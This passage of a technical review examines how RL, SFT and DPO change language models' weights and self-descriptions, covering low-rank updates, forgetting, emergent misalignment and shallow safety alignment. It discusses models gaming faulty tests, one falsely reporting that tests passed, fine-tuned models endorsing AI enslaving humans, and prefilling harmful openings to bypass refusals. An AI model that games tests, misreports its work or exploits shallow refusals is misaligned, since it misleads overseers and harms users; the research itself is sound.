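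This is consistent with the finding that separate runs tend to change the same weights. Suppose one run adds 0.1 to all four weights on a matrix's diagonal, and another adds 0.1 to the first and third but subtracts 0.1 from the second and fourth. Both runs change the same four weights, but the cosine similarity between their updates is zero. The problems, the sampled answers and chance may influence whether each weight increases or decreases.

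A cosine similarity near zero is weaker evidence against a shared direction than it seems. The paired models came from different projects, so their training differed in more than the random seed. And if two updates shared only their first component, and it held 4% of the energy in each, their cosine similarity would be just 0.04. Two other results make a shared direction less likely. Averaging the weights of two such models would have kept a shared component at full strength, but the averaged model was worse at mathematics than the originals. Ye and colleagues also compared a rank-1 adapter directly with the first component from full training and found a similarity near zero. The output patterns, u, matched somewhat better than the input patterns, v.

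The findings are consistent if many different directions can produce the same improvement. The model has to learn only a little information from RL, and each run encodes it differently. Full training also makes small changes across the rest of the matrix, which raise the rank to nearly the maximum but add little to performance on new problems.

### The kind of low rank that the hypothesis needs

The hypothesis doesn't need updates of low numerical rank. It needs a few directions to carry most of the change in behaviour, and the mathematics results support that. But it also needs those directions to have little effect when someone asks the model about itself. A single component changes a layer's output by

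σ₁u₁(v₁ · x)

where v₁ · x measures how much of the pattern v₁ is present in the input. Take the coding model that RL has taught to game tests. If v₁ responds to something found only in coding tasks, then v₁ · x is close to zero for the question "do you game tests?", and the component leaves the answer alone. If v₁ responds to something found in every conversation, such as the start of an answer, the same rank-1 update affects everything the model writes. A change of style, which is what Morris and colleagues suspect, could well be of this second kind. The weaker components matter too, since they hold most of the energy and together respond to almost any input. Because these experiments tested models mainly on mathematics, they don't show how large any of these effects is for questions about a model's character.

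Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from mathematics and code, and Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics. The argument about information should carry over to training on values, because a judge's score for an answer contains few bits whatever the judge is scoring. A very small adapter could probably hold what a model learns from RL that rewards breaking a rule. Documents that describe a character contain far more information, and Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters fall behind in SFT once the data exceed what they can hold. So teaching a character may take a much larger update than training a model to act against it. Small updates can still have wide effects, and a later section describes tiny adapters that make a model misbehave well beyond the task they were trained on.

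## Why does reinforcement learning change so little, and what does it leave intact?

A reward carries little information, but that alone doesn't explain why RL changes a model so little. Full training can alter every weight, and a score of 0 or 1 doesn't require the algorithm to leave most of them unchanged. Researchers have looked for the reason in the text RL trains on, which the model writes itself, and in the structure the network already has when RL begins.

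### One step of training

PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are policy-gradient methods. Once the grader has scored the model's responses y to a problem x, the algorithm works out each response's advantage A(x, y), which is its score relative to the others. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss_RL = − average of A(x, y) · log π(y | x), over responses the model wrote

A response with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. SFT reduces a similar quantity:

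loss_SFT = − average of log π(y | x), over the training examples

The invented coding model games 2 out of 100 faulty tests. Suppose honest programs always fail those tests and gamed ones always pass. If the model writes eight programs for a problem with a faulty test, there is an 85% chance that all eight are honest. They then all score 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If exactly one program games the test, the average score is 0.125, so that program has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest program has −0.125. (GRPO usually rescales these numbers, but the signs stay the same.) The update makes gaming slightly more probable. Once the model games 10% of faulty tests, 57% of the groups of eight will include a gamed program, so gaming increases faster.

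The average in loss_RL covers only the model's own responses, so a step can only make responses the model already produces more or less likely. But each step also changes the responses it produces in later steps, so a long run can still end far from where it began.

### The nearest policy that earns the reward

Suppose the passing 2% consists of 1.5% in which the model hard-codes the answer and 0.5% in which it edits the test. If RL only removes the failing responses and scales up the rest, the model ends up hard-coding 75% of the time and editing the test 25% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that always earn a pass-or-fail reward, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Here the divergence is log(1/0.02), or about 3.9. A policy that always edits the test would earn the same reward at a divergence of log(1/0.005), or about 5.3,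 and SFT on examples of test editing would push the model towards that policy.

They also prove that repeated policy-gradient steps lead to the nearest fully rewarded policy that the model can represent. The proof requires the possible policies to form a mathematically convenient family. A neural network's policies generally don't, so the proof explains a tendency, which they call RL's Razor, but doesn't guarantee anything about a real run.

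Even the nearest policy that succeeds at a task can be far from the original one. If a model already solves a mathematics problem half the time, always solving it requires a divergence of only 0.69. RL that makes a rare behaviour routine has to move the policy much further, and the hypothesis concerns this kind of RL. Most of the evidence on what RL preserves comes from training on tasks at which the model already often succeeds.

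### A limit on each step

Zhu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to single steps, showing that a small on-policy step moves the policy no further, in KL divergence, than the distance to its reweighted target. This holds for methods with a KL penalty. Methods without one usually have clipping, which removes the incentive to move the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, there is no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.10 to above 0.12 in one step. If every ratio stays in the range, the divergence per step is at most of the order of ε², which fits the earlier finding that removing the penalty barely affects sparsity. This limit is approximate because clipping doesn't prevent ratios from leaving the range.

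Even if each step can change the policy only a little, the changes can add up over a whole run. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model without a KL penalty, its divergence from the starting policy rose steadily throughout.

They then turn the limit on behaviour into a limit on weights. If a step has a KL divergence of at most K, the total size of the weight change is at most about

√(2K / μ)

where μ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to a change in the least sensitive direction that the update uses. With K = 0.0002, the limit is 0.02 if μ is 1 but 0.2 if μ is 0.01. So a small change in behaviour guarantees a small change in weights only if the outputs are sensitive to those weights. According to the next part of the theory, RL mostly changes the model in directions where the outputs are not very sensitive. There, the KL limit explains less, and the small learning rates used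 in RL probably explain more.

### Away from the dominant directions

The second part of the theory concerns where the changes go, and the third is rounding, covered earlier. Any weight matrix W splits into singular terms, as the update matrices did in the previous section, and the strongest terms are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that pre-training gives these directions a structure that the model's outputs are very sensitive to, and that RL mostly leaves these directions alone.

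The argument for this rests partly on standard theorems. An update of size s changes each singular value by at most s. It rotates the space of the k strongest directions by an angle whose sine is at most s divided by the gap between the kth singular value and the next. If the update has size 0.01 and the gap is 0.5, the rotation is at most about 1.1 degrees. But these theorems show only that any small update, including one from SFT, preserves the strongest directions. They don't show that RL steers away from those directions.

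The measurements therefore matter more. To track how far the singular values σ had drifted, the team calculated

‖σ(W after) − σ(W before)‖ / ‖σ(W before)‖

and they measured rotation by the angles between the old and new dominant directions. They plotted the results for each layer. In the fairest comparison, SFT and RL had each trained the same 14-billion-weight model to similar mathematics scores. RL left the singular values almost identical and rotated the dominant directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The same pattern appeared in models that RL had trained as web-browsing and shopping agents.

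In a second test, the team looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its strongest terms alone and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights." RL visibly changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and more of the weights close to zero. Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern, because it hides more changes in large weights, and principal weights tend to be large.

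Experiments that train only selected weights give somewhat better evidence. After 320 steps of RL, a model averaged 53.8% on four mathematics tests when only the principal half of its weights could change, 55.4% when only the other half could, and 57.4% when all of them could. The order was the same after 500 steps. RL can evidently still learn through principal weights, though less well. The 13-coefficient adapter from the previous section also learned well, although it worked only through the two strongest singular terms of each matrix. It seems that RL usually avoids the dominant directions but does not need to.

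In their last test, Zhu and colleagues examined why separate RL runs tend to change the same weights. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights both changed divided by the number at least one changed. In one block of a small model, this overlap averaged between 0.55 and 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. They then altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In both layers they applied rotations to two matrices that cancel each other out, and in one they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. When they repeated RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

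This shows that the form in which the pretrained weights are stored determines which of them change, but it is weaker evidence about dominant directions. A rotation keeps all the singular values and only expresses the directions in different coordinates. With plain SGD, RL would change the model's behaviour in exactly the same way after the rotation, but through different positions in the matrix. The overlap would then collapse even if RL treated the dominant directions just as before.

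If SFT rewrites dominant directions and RL mostly avoids them, a character taught through documents might be stored where RL changes little. That would support the hypothesis, but Zhu and colleagues evaluated their own models only on mathematics. They did not test where a model stores its description of itself, or whether that description survives RL.

### What RL forgets

Training a network on a new task often damages abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared this damage under RL and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs had a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct answers written by larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

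A model that learns less may also forget less, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. At the same performance on the new task, the RL models scored nearly as well as before on older abilities, while the SFT models scored much worse. The difference was largest for mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss in other abilities.

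A much smaller experiment, using a three-layer network, tested what predicts forgetting. The network first learned to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. For digits, any number of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many policies were therefore equally correct, as they are in open-ended writing. About 500 runs per method gave a wide range of outcomes.

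In the small experiment, the KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Sparsity could not explain the differences, since in these experiments it came only from rounding.

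This is a problem for the first claim in the chain, because if retention depends on how far the policy moves, counting unchanged weights is the wrong way to predict whether a self-description survives.

### On-policy data or RL?

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain why it causes less forgetting. In RL, the model learns from its own responses, and it learns from bad responses as well as good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues used four training methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these two differences.

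| | Learns from good responses only | Learns from good and bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Responses from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which in effect trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO, a preference-training method, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So the advantage comes from training on the model's own responses, and negative examples aren't needed.

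Two further controls show that training can limit forgetting without on-policy data. In the digit experiment, the team calculated which correct labels would keep the policy closest to the original. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than the one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depends on which policy the training leads to, and on-policy training usually leads to one near the original. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites later work that also found less forgetting from SFT when the examples were close to the model's own output.

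Six benchmarks tested the language models' older abilities, covering common sense, general knowledge, popular misconceptions, ambiguous pronouns, following instructions and writing code. None measures whether a model can still state its rules or predict what it will do. The team also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This suggests that RL changes little about how a model represents text unrelated to its training, which could include a description of its character. But text about the rules on gaming tests is related to RL that rewards gaming them, so the Wikipedia result may not apply to it.

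### Evidence that RL forgets too

Several 2026 studies dispute the stronger claim that RL protects a model from forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, took a 4-billion-weight model that reads images and trained it on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

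| | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | On 11 outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |

Before any training, the model averaged 59.5 on the outside benchmarks. GRPO therefore caused substantial forgetting, though only about half as much as SFT. The differences also varied widely across benchmarks. On one benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, the model's score fell from 68.2 to 47.6 after GRPO, below the 51.2 it scored after SFT.

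Luo and colleagues also question the use of KL divergence on the new task as a predictor. What matters, they argue, is how far the policy has moved on the old task, and the two agree only when the tasks are similar. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

B · √(H · K_old / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and K_old is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The limit is very loose. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of only 0.001 per token would still allow a loss of 0.71. But it does identify the right place to measure. For a model's character, the old task is answering questions about itself, so researchers should measure the divergence on those questions rather than on the coding tasks.

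Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found that responses with the same reward can differ widely in how far they depart from the earlier policy, and that this drift correlates strongly with forgetting. Reward alone therefore doesn't lead RL to the solution nearest the earlier policy. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that low forgetting in robot models required a pretrained model, on-policy RL and low-rank adapters together, and that removing any of the three brought catastrophic forgetting back.

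*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) supports the weaker claim that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. It compares the two on science questions by measuring damage to circuits, the groups of attention heads that carry out particular tasks. RL preserved more of the original circuits but learned the new task more slowly. None of these four studies reports testing what a model says about itself.

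### Adding a skill to knowledge

*Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that knowing and doing can be separated in the weights. The researchers wanted models to learn new documents by SFT and then use that knowledge, but SFT alone often fails to achieve this. In one example, a model trained on descriptions of software tools correctly recalled the tool for downloading an Instagram post. When the tool returned a message that the account was private, the model tried to call tools that didn't exist.

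Their method, Parametric Skill Transfer, first trains a model on one set of documents by SFT and then uses RL to train it to answer questions about them from memory. Subtracting the weights before RL from the weights after it leaves a "skill vector". The researchers then train a fresh copy of the model on different documents by SFT and add the vector:

θ_final = θ_SFT on new documents + (θ_RL − θ_SFT on old documents)

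The vector gives the second model much of the benefit of RL without any RL training of its own. For short Wikipedia passages, it raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9% when the model learned one passage at a time, and from 43.4% to 49.2% when the model learned 2,067 together. For documents averaging more than 21,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 38.1%. A vector from RL on film-related tools raised the average success rate in 20 other categories of tools from 21.9% to 32.2%.

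Tang and colleagues explain this by the angle between the SFT and RL updates, which were almost exactly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity was about −0.002 in all three settings. Two SFT updates on different documents had a similarity of 0.031, and two RL updates 0.026. The team takes this difference as evidence that knowledge and skill occupy separate parts of weight space.

The difference is real but small in absolute terms. A similarity of 0.031 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, so even two updates that both add knowledge are nearly orthogonal. The researchers also show that orthogonal updates produce orthogonal signals on average, but they assume that a layer's inputs vary equally in every direction. Even if that were true, later layers combine the signals, so one could still affect how the model uses the other.

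The order of training also matters, so the updates are not fully independent. On ten long documents, SFT alone gave 32.9% accuracy, and adding the skill vector afterwards gave 44.6%. Teaching the documents by SFT to a model already trained with RL gave only 30.3%. The later SFT had erased the benefit of RL, even though such updates were nearly orthogonal in the team's other measurements. All the experiments used 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models, and the knowledge was facts from documents and descriptions of tools, not values or rules.

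In character training, the documents correspond to a constitution, and the answers from memory correspond to a model's description of its own rules. The skill vector contained none of the new facts, yet it changed the accuracy of the answers from memory by up to 17 percentage points. So RL can change a model's answers about something it has learned, even if the knowledge itself stays in place. Accuracy improved in this experiment, where the reward favoured accurate answers. RL on coding tasks doesn't reward accurate answers about a character, and a later section describes a reward that damaged a model's declarative knowledge.

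## Does a small change in the weights stay a confined change in behaviour?

A formula from calculus connects a change in a model's weights to a change in what the model says about itself, at least for small updates.

### What makes an answer change

Let s be something the model might say about itself, and let log p(s) be the logarithm of the probability that it says so when asked. The gradient of log p(s) is a list with one entry per weight, which gives how fast log p(s) rises as that weight increases. If training changes the weights by Δθ, then

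change in log p(s) ≈ ∇ log p(s) · Δθ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The approximation gets worse as the update grows, because the gradient changes along the way.

A network with only four weights can illustrate this. The log-probability of gaming a test has the gradient (1, 1, 0, 0), so it depends on the first two weights. The answer "I sometimes game tests" is labelled s. The table shows how two updates change the log-probability of gaming, and that of s for two possible gradients of s.

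| Update | Gaming | s, if its gradient is (0, 0, 1, 1) | s, if its gradient is (1, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Dense: (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

A rise of 0.4 makes an output about 1.5 times as likely. If s depends on the last two weights, neither update affects it, because the sparse update doesn't change those weights and the dense update's changes to them cancel out. If s depends on the first and third weights, changing a single weight changes the description as much as it changes the gaming. The result depends on the overlap between the update and the gradient of the description, and the formula doesn't include the number of changed weights.

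Sparsity alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will describe its character the same way, since RL changes weights in almost every matrix. Tang and colleagues found that updates were almost perpendicular to each other, but that doesn't guarantee it either, because they didn't compare the updates with the gradient of an answer.

The training algorithm also chooses the update for a reason. Under plain SGD, a step that makes gaming more likely is a multiple of the gradient of gaming, so its effect on the description depends on how far the two gradients overlap. For a single token and a single weight matrix, Ye and colleagues derive a gradient of the form δxᵀ. Here x is the input to the layer, and δ measures how the token's probability responds to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

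(δ₁ · δ₂)(x₁ · x₂)

A step taken on a coding task therefore changes an answer about gaming tests only if the layer receives similar inputs in both contexts and the two outputs are sensitive to similar changes in what the layer produces. If the cosine similarity is 0.5 for the inputs and 0.1 for the sensitivities, the gradients have a similarity of 0.05. The effect on a whole answer is a sum of many such products, over all its tokens and all the matrices, and they may reinforce each other or cancel. Adam rescales the step for each weight, so this calculation is only a guide for most real training runs.

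In a network with billions of weights, two randomly chosen gradients would be almost perpendicular, which favours the hypothesis. But the gradients for gaming a test and for talking about gaming a test are not random, since the two contexts share some words. Anyone with a model's weights from before and after RL could estimate the overlap by taking the dot product of the update and the gradient of a self-description. Most relevant experiments have instead measured how far the effects of a small change spread.

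### Skills in a few thousand weights

Some early evidence supports confinement. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on 13 text-classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then looked for the weights that carried each new skill. Their method, grafting, gives a chosen set of weights their fine-tuned values and leaves all the others as they were before fine-tuning:

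θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pretrained

where γ is a list of ones (for the chosen weights) and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An optimisation procedure searched for the best choice. Sets of at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. With plenty of training data, average accuracy fell from 92% to 91.3% on tasks about one sentence and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two.

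The team also trained one model on eight datasets at once and searched for a separate set of weights for each. The sets barely overlapped. Grafting the weights for one task improved that task and a few similar ones, such as another sentiment test, but did little for the rest. In that model, a very small change in the weights made a confined change in behaviour.

However, the search kept only the part of the update that worked on its own. An ordinary fine-tuned model keeps the whole update, whose effects can spread further. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three tasks in sequence, its accuracy on the first fell from 88.0% to 67.5%. To hold it at 86.5%, they had to train a separate set of weights for each task and reset the others before each test.

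When the set of grafted weights was small, choosing the weights that had moved furthest in training worked much worse than using the optimised choice. So the weights that changed most are a poor guide to which weights matter for a skill. The main results came from models trained with SGD. After training on a single task with AdamW, which is closer to what most RL runs use, no small set of weights performed well unless the team had penalised movement during training. Small sets worked again in a model trained with AdamW on several tasks together. RL on a broad mixture of tasks might resemble the multi-task case more, but these models were classifiers, and the experiment involved no RL.

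### Abilities under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning mostly leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin transformation, or "wrapper", on top. They trained a small network to count letters in strings, with far more examples for the letter *a* than for *b*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had one more *b* than *a*, so the network could count the *a*'s and add one.

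When the researchers fine-tuned such a network at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. They could also read the number of a's from the network's internal signals, so the network was still counting them.

They ran a similar test on models that write short children's stories, which they had fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. One of these models put a twist in 12% of its stories, which rose to 56% after 30 steps of training to bring twists back. A control model that had seen no twists in pre-training also started at 12% but reached only 31%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the researchers judged very few stories at each point. The loss during retraining, which doesn't depend on that count, also fell much faster in the models that had once written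 twists.

If a character works in the same way, its description could survive RL inside the network. But the hypothesis also requires the model to give that description when asked. The counting networks did not meet this second requirement. When pre-training had included few examples of b, their accuracy at counting a's dropped quickly during fine-tuning, even though the count was still present internally. The wrapper occupied only a few neurons, but it changed answers on the old task as well as the new one.

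### Bypassing toxic neurons

Preference training provides a more realistic case. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, an early language model, to avoid toxic text. They used DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. They then examined the MLP layers, which contain thousands of neurons each. A layer's output is

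m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is a fixed pattern that neuron i adds and mᵢ is how strongly the current input activates that neuron. In some neurons, the pattern makes insults and swear words more likely.

DPO reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the neurons that promote toxic text were still there. Each part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic neurons activated less often because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted their inputs. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons ten times more sensitive to their inputs, toxicity returned to 0.458. They argue that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

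Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found this account incomplete in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a study of GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each model before DPO, they set the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction in toxicity. Most of the rest came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a small net reduction.

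Lee's finding that the old patterns survive still stands, and it fits the idea that RL leaves a model's description of its character in place. The later finding gives less support to a hypothesis that depends on changes staying confined, because DPO barely altered the weights but shifted neuron activations throughout the network, by an average of 0.66% in Llama-3.1-8B and 16.71% in Mistral-7B.

Although training barely changed the weights, it also affected predictions on text that was not toxic. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On Wikipedia text, the logarithm of Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 1.94 to 2.69, so perplexity roughly doubled. In GPT-2 medium, perplexity rose by only about 7%. The test text was related to the training data, since the training pairs began with prompts from the same Wikipedia collection.

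### Small adapters with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow bad behaviour. Experiments on it suggest that small updates can have broad effects, so a low-rank adapter may not be a good way to teach a model one bad habit and nothing else.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On prompts that had nothing to do with code, the model then acted deceptively, gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. That last assertion expresses a value, so training on code had changed what the model endorsed, which the hypothesis says should stay the same.

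Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how this depends on the size of the update. They trained adapters of different ranks for Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, none about code, and counted the answers that a judge model rated as coherent and misaligned.

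| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The model misbehaved most widely with the smallest adapter, although it had hardly learned the habit in the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained every weight, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned. The figures are rough, since the team's main comparison gave 3.4% at rank 32 rather than 5.1%. The pattern may also be specific to this model, because versions with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time or less at every rank.

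Training every weight did not always keep the effects narrow either. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the same 32-billion-weight model on harmful medical advice, about 22% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned. The same method gave 0.3% with insecure code, so the training data made the difference. A large update can therefore have narrow or broad effects, as in the example with four weights.

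*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three more models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside the subject of their training, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The researchers also measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, which is close to the quantity in the formula. On ten held-out pairs of answers, the average rise was between 0.290 and 0.296 in all three models. The medical model had written the fixed answers, yet training on finance or sports raised their relative log-likelihood by about the same amount. All three narrow updates had overlapped with the gradients of the same answers.

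Drake and Eberstadt used SFT in all these runs, as did Betley's team. The results show that a tiny update can change what a model says about unrelated matters, but RL may have different effects because it starts from what the model already writes. A later section covers whether misaligned models also describe themselves correctly.

### A persona that training can strengthen

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the spread to a persona direction, which they calculated as the difference between the model's average internal activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones. This direction seems to exist before post-training, since a classifier could pick out misaligned text from the base model's activations with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

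Rank-1 training on insecure code moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.17. At rank 64 the similarity was 0.05, and training every weight moved activations slightly away from that direction (−0.10). The suggested explanation is that a rank-1 adapter, unlike a larger update, has too little capacity to learn a separate habit of writing insecure code. Training can reduce the error more easily by strengthening a general tendency to do harm, which makes insecure code a little more likely, along with other harmful behaviour.

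Full training shifted the activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did but produced much less misalignment, so the size of the update does not explain the difference.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* supports part of this explanation. In its experiments, models could learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. A commenter on the post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* suggests an intuitive reason. To learn a rule that applies only in some situations, the model must learn a link between input and output, while a change of personality applies everywhere. The commenter adds that some personalities are conditional, such as one that hacks hard problems and behaves well on easy ones. A model with that personality could game tests and still sound honest in conversation.

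Experiments that change activations directly show that such directions affect behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt added the persona direction from one model to another that shared only its pre-training, and 2.8% of the second model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same strength. Removing the direction from a badly misaligned model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a direction built from a narrow task to a model's activations as it ran caused broad misalignment without changing any weights, though the severity varied considerably between models.

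However, a single direction does not fully explain the misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction during full training on harmful medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. The result held in three runs with different random seeds, and steering with random directions had no such effect. They also found that different kinds of harmful training data produce persona directions that only partly overlap.

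Drake and Eberstadt's account complicates the hypothesis. A character taught by a developer may also work like a persona that influences many kinds of answers. RL that rewards gaming tests could weaken that persona, and the model's answers about itself would then probably change too. Or RL could build a separate habit for coding tasks and leave those answers unchanged. On their account, a separate habit is more likely when training has plenty of capacity. So a self-description might survive full RL training because the update has enough capacity to be specific, which is almost the opposite of surviving because the update is small.

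Whether a change in behaviour stays confined also depends on what the training examples imply about the model. Drake and Eberstadt also tried inoculation, a method in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour. It reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code from 4.75% to zero. Writing insecure code on request is weaker evidence that a model does harm unasked, so training on such examples is less likely to make it do so. Faulty tests in RL don't come with such a request unless the developer adds one.

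### Cheating less without losing sight of the problem

A study of test gaming more directly supports the idea that behaviour can change while knowledge stays the same. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating. They also had the model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which mentioned cheating. They took the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of story as a direction for "task badness".

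On one of the impossible tasks, the model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of the task-badness direction from its activations reduced this to 39%. In the runs without cheating, 99% of the model's replies after a failed attempt still pointed out the contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. On another task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%, and the model identified the contradictions just as often.

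Subtracting twice as much had wider effects. Cheating stopped altogether, but the share of replies that mentioned the contradiction fell to 10%. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that tests had passed, even straight after a message that they had failed. These rates come from single programming tasks, and the link between task badness and cheating was weaker in gpt-oss-20b.

The experiment changed activations rather than weights, and it measured what the model knew about its task, not about its own character. It still shows the limits of the first-order formula. At a moderate strength, the change altered behaviour but not the relevant knowledge, while doubling the strength damaged both. A self-description that survives a short RL run may therefore not survive a longer one, even if RL keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

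## What is shallow about safety training?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers often call the effect of this safety training shallow. They can mean that it changes only the opening tokens of a response, that refusal depends on a few weights or one internal signal in the network, or that later training can easily undo it. A model may be shallow in one of these ways and not in the others, so we can't infer much about how long a refusal habit will last from evidence about the opening tokens. Work on all three has also found models that recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway, which resembles the hypothesised gap between what a model says of its character and how it acts.

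### The opening tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they came from. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a compromised model. At every position k in an answer y to a request x, they measured

KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…y₍k₋₁₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…y₍k₋₁₎) )

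The divergence at position 30 measures how differently the chat model and the base model continue a harmful answer after its first 29 tokens. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and clearly lower after them, so safety training had mainly changed how the models begin an answer.

Changing how a model's answers begin is enough to make the model look safe, because even a base model tends to finish a refusal that has already begun. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

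Suppose a base model gives the first token of some harmful answer a probability of 0.5, and safety training lowers this to 0.001 but leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged. The whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, since its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But if the first token appears anyway, the rest is as likely as before. Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved much like this. It normally refused all the test requests, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when its response was started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it was started with the first forty.

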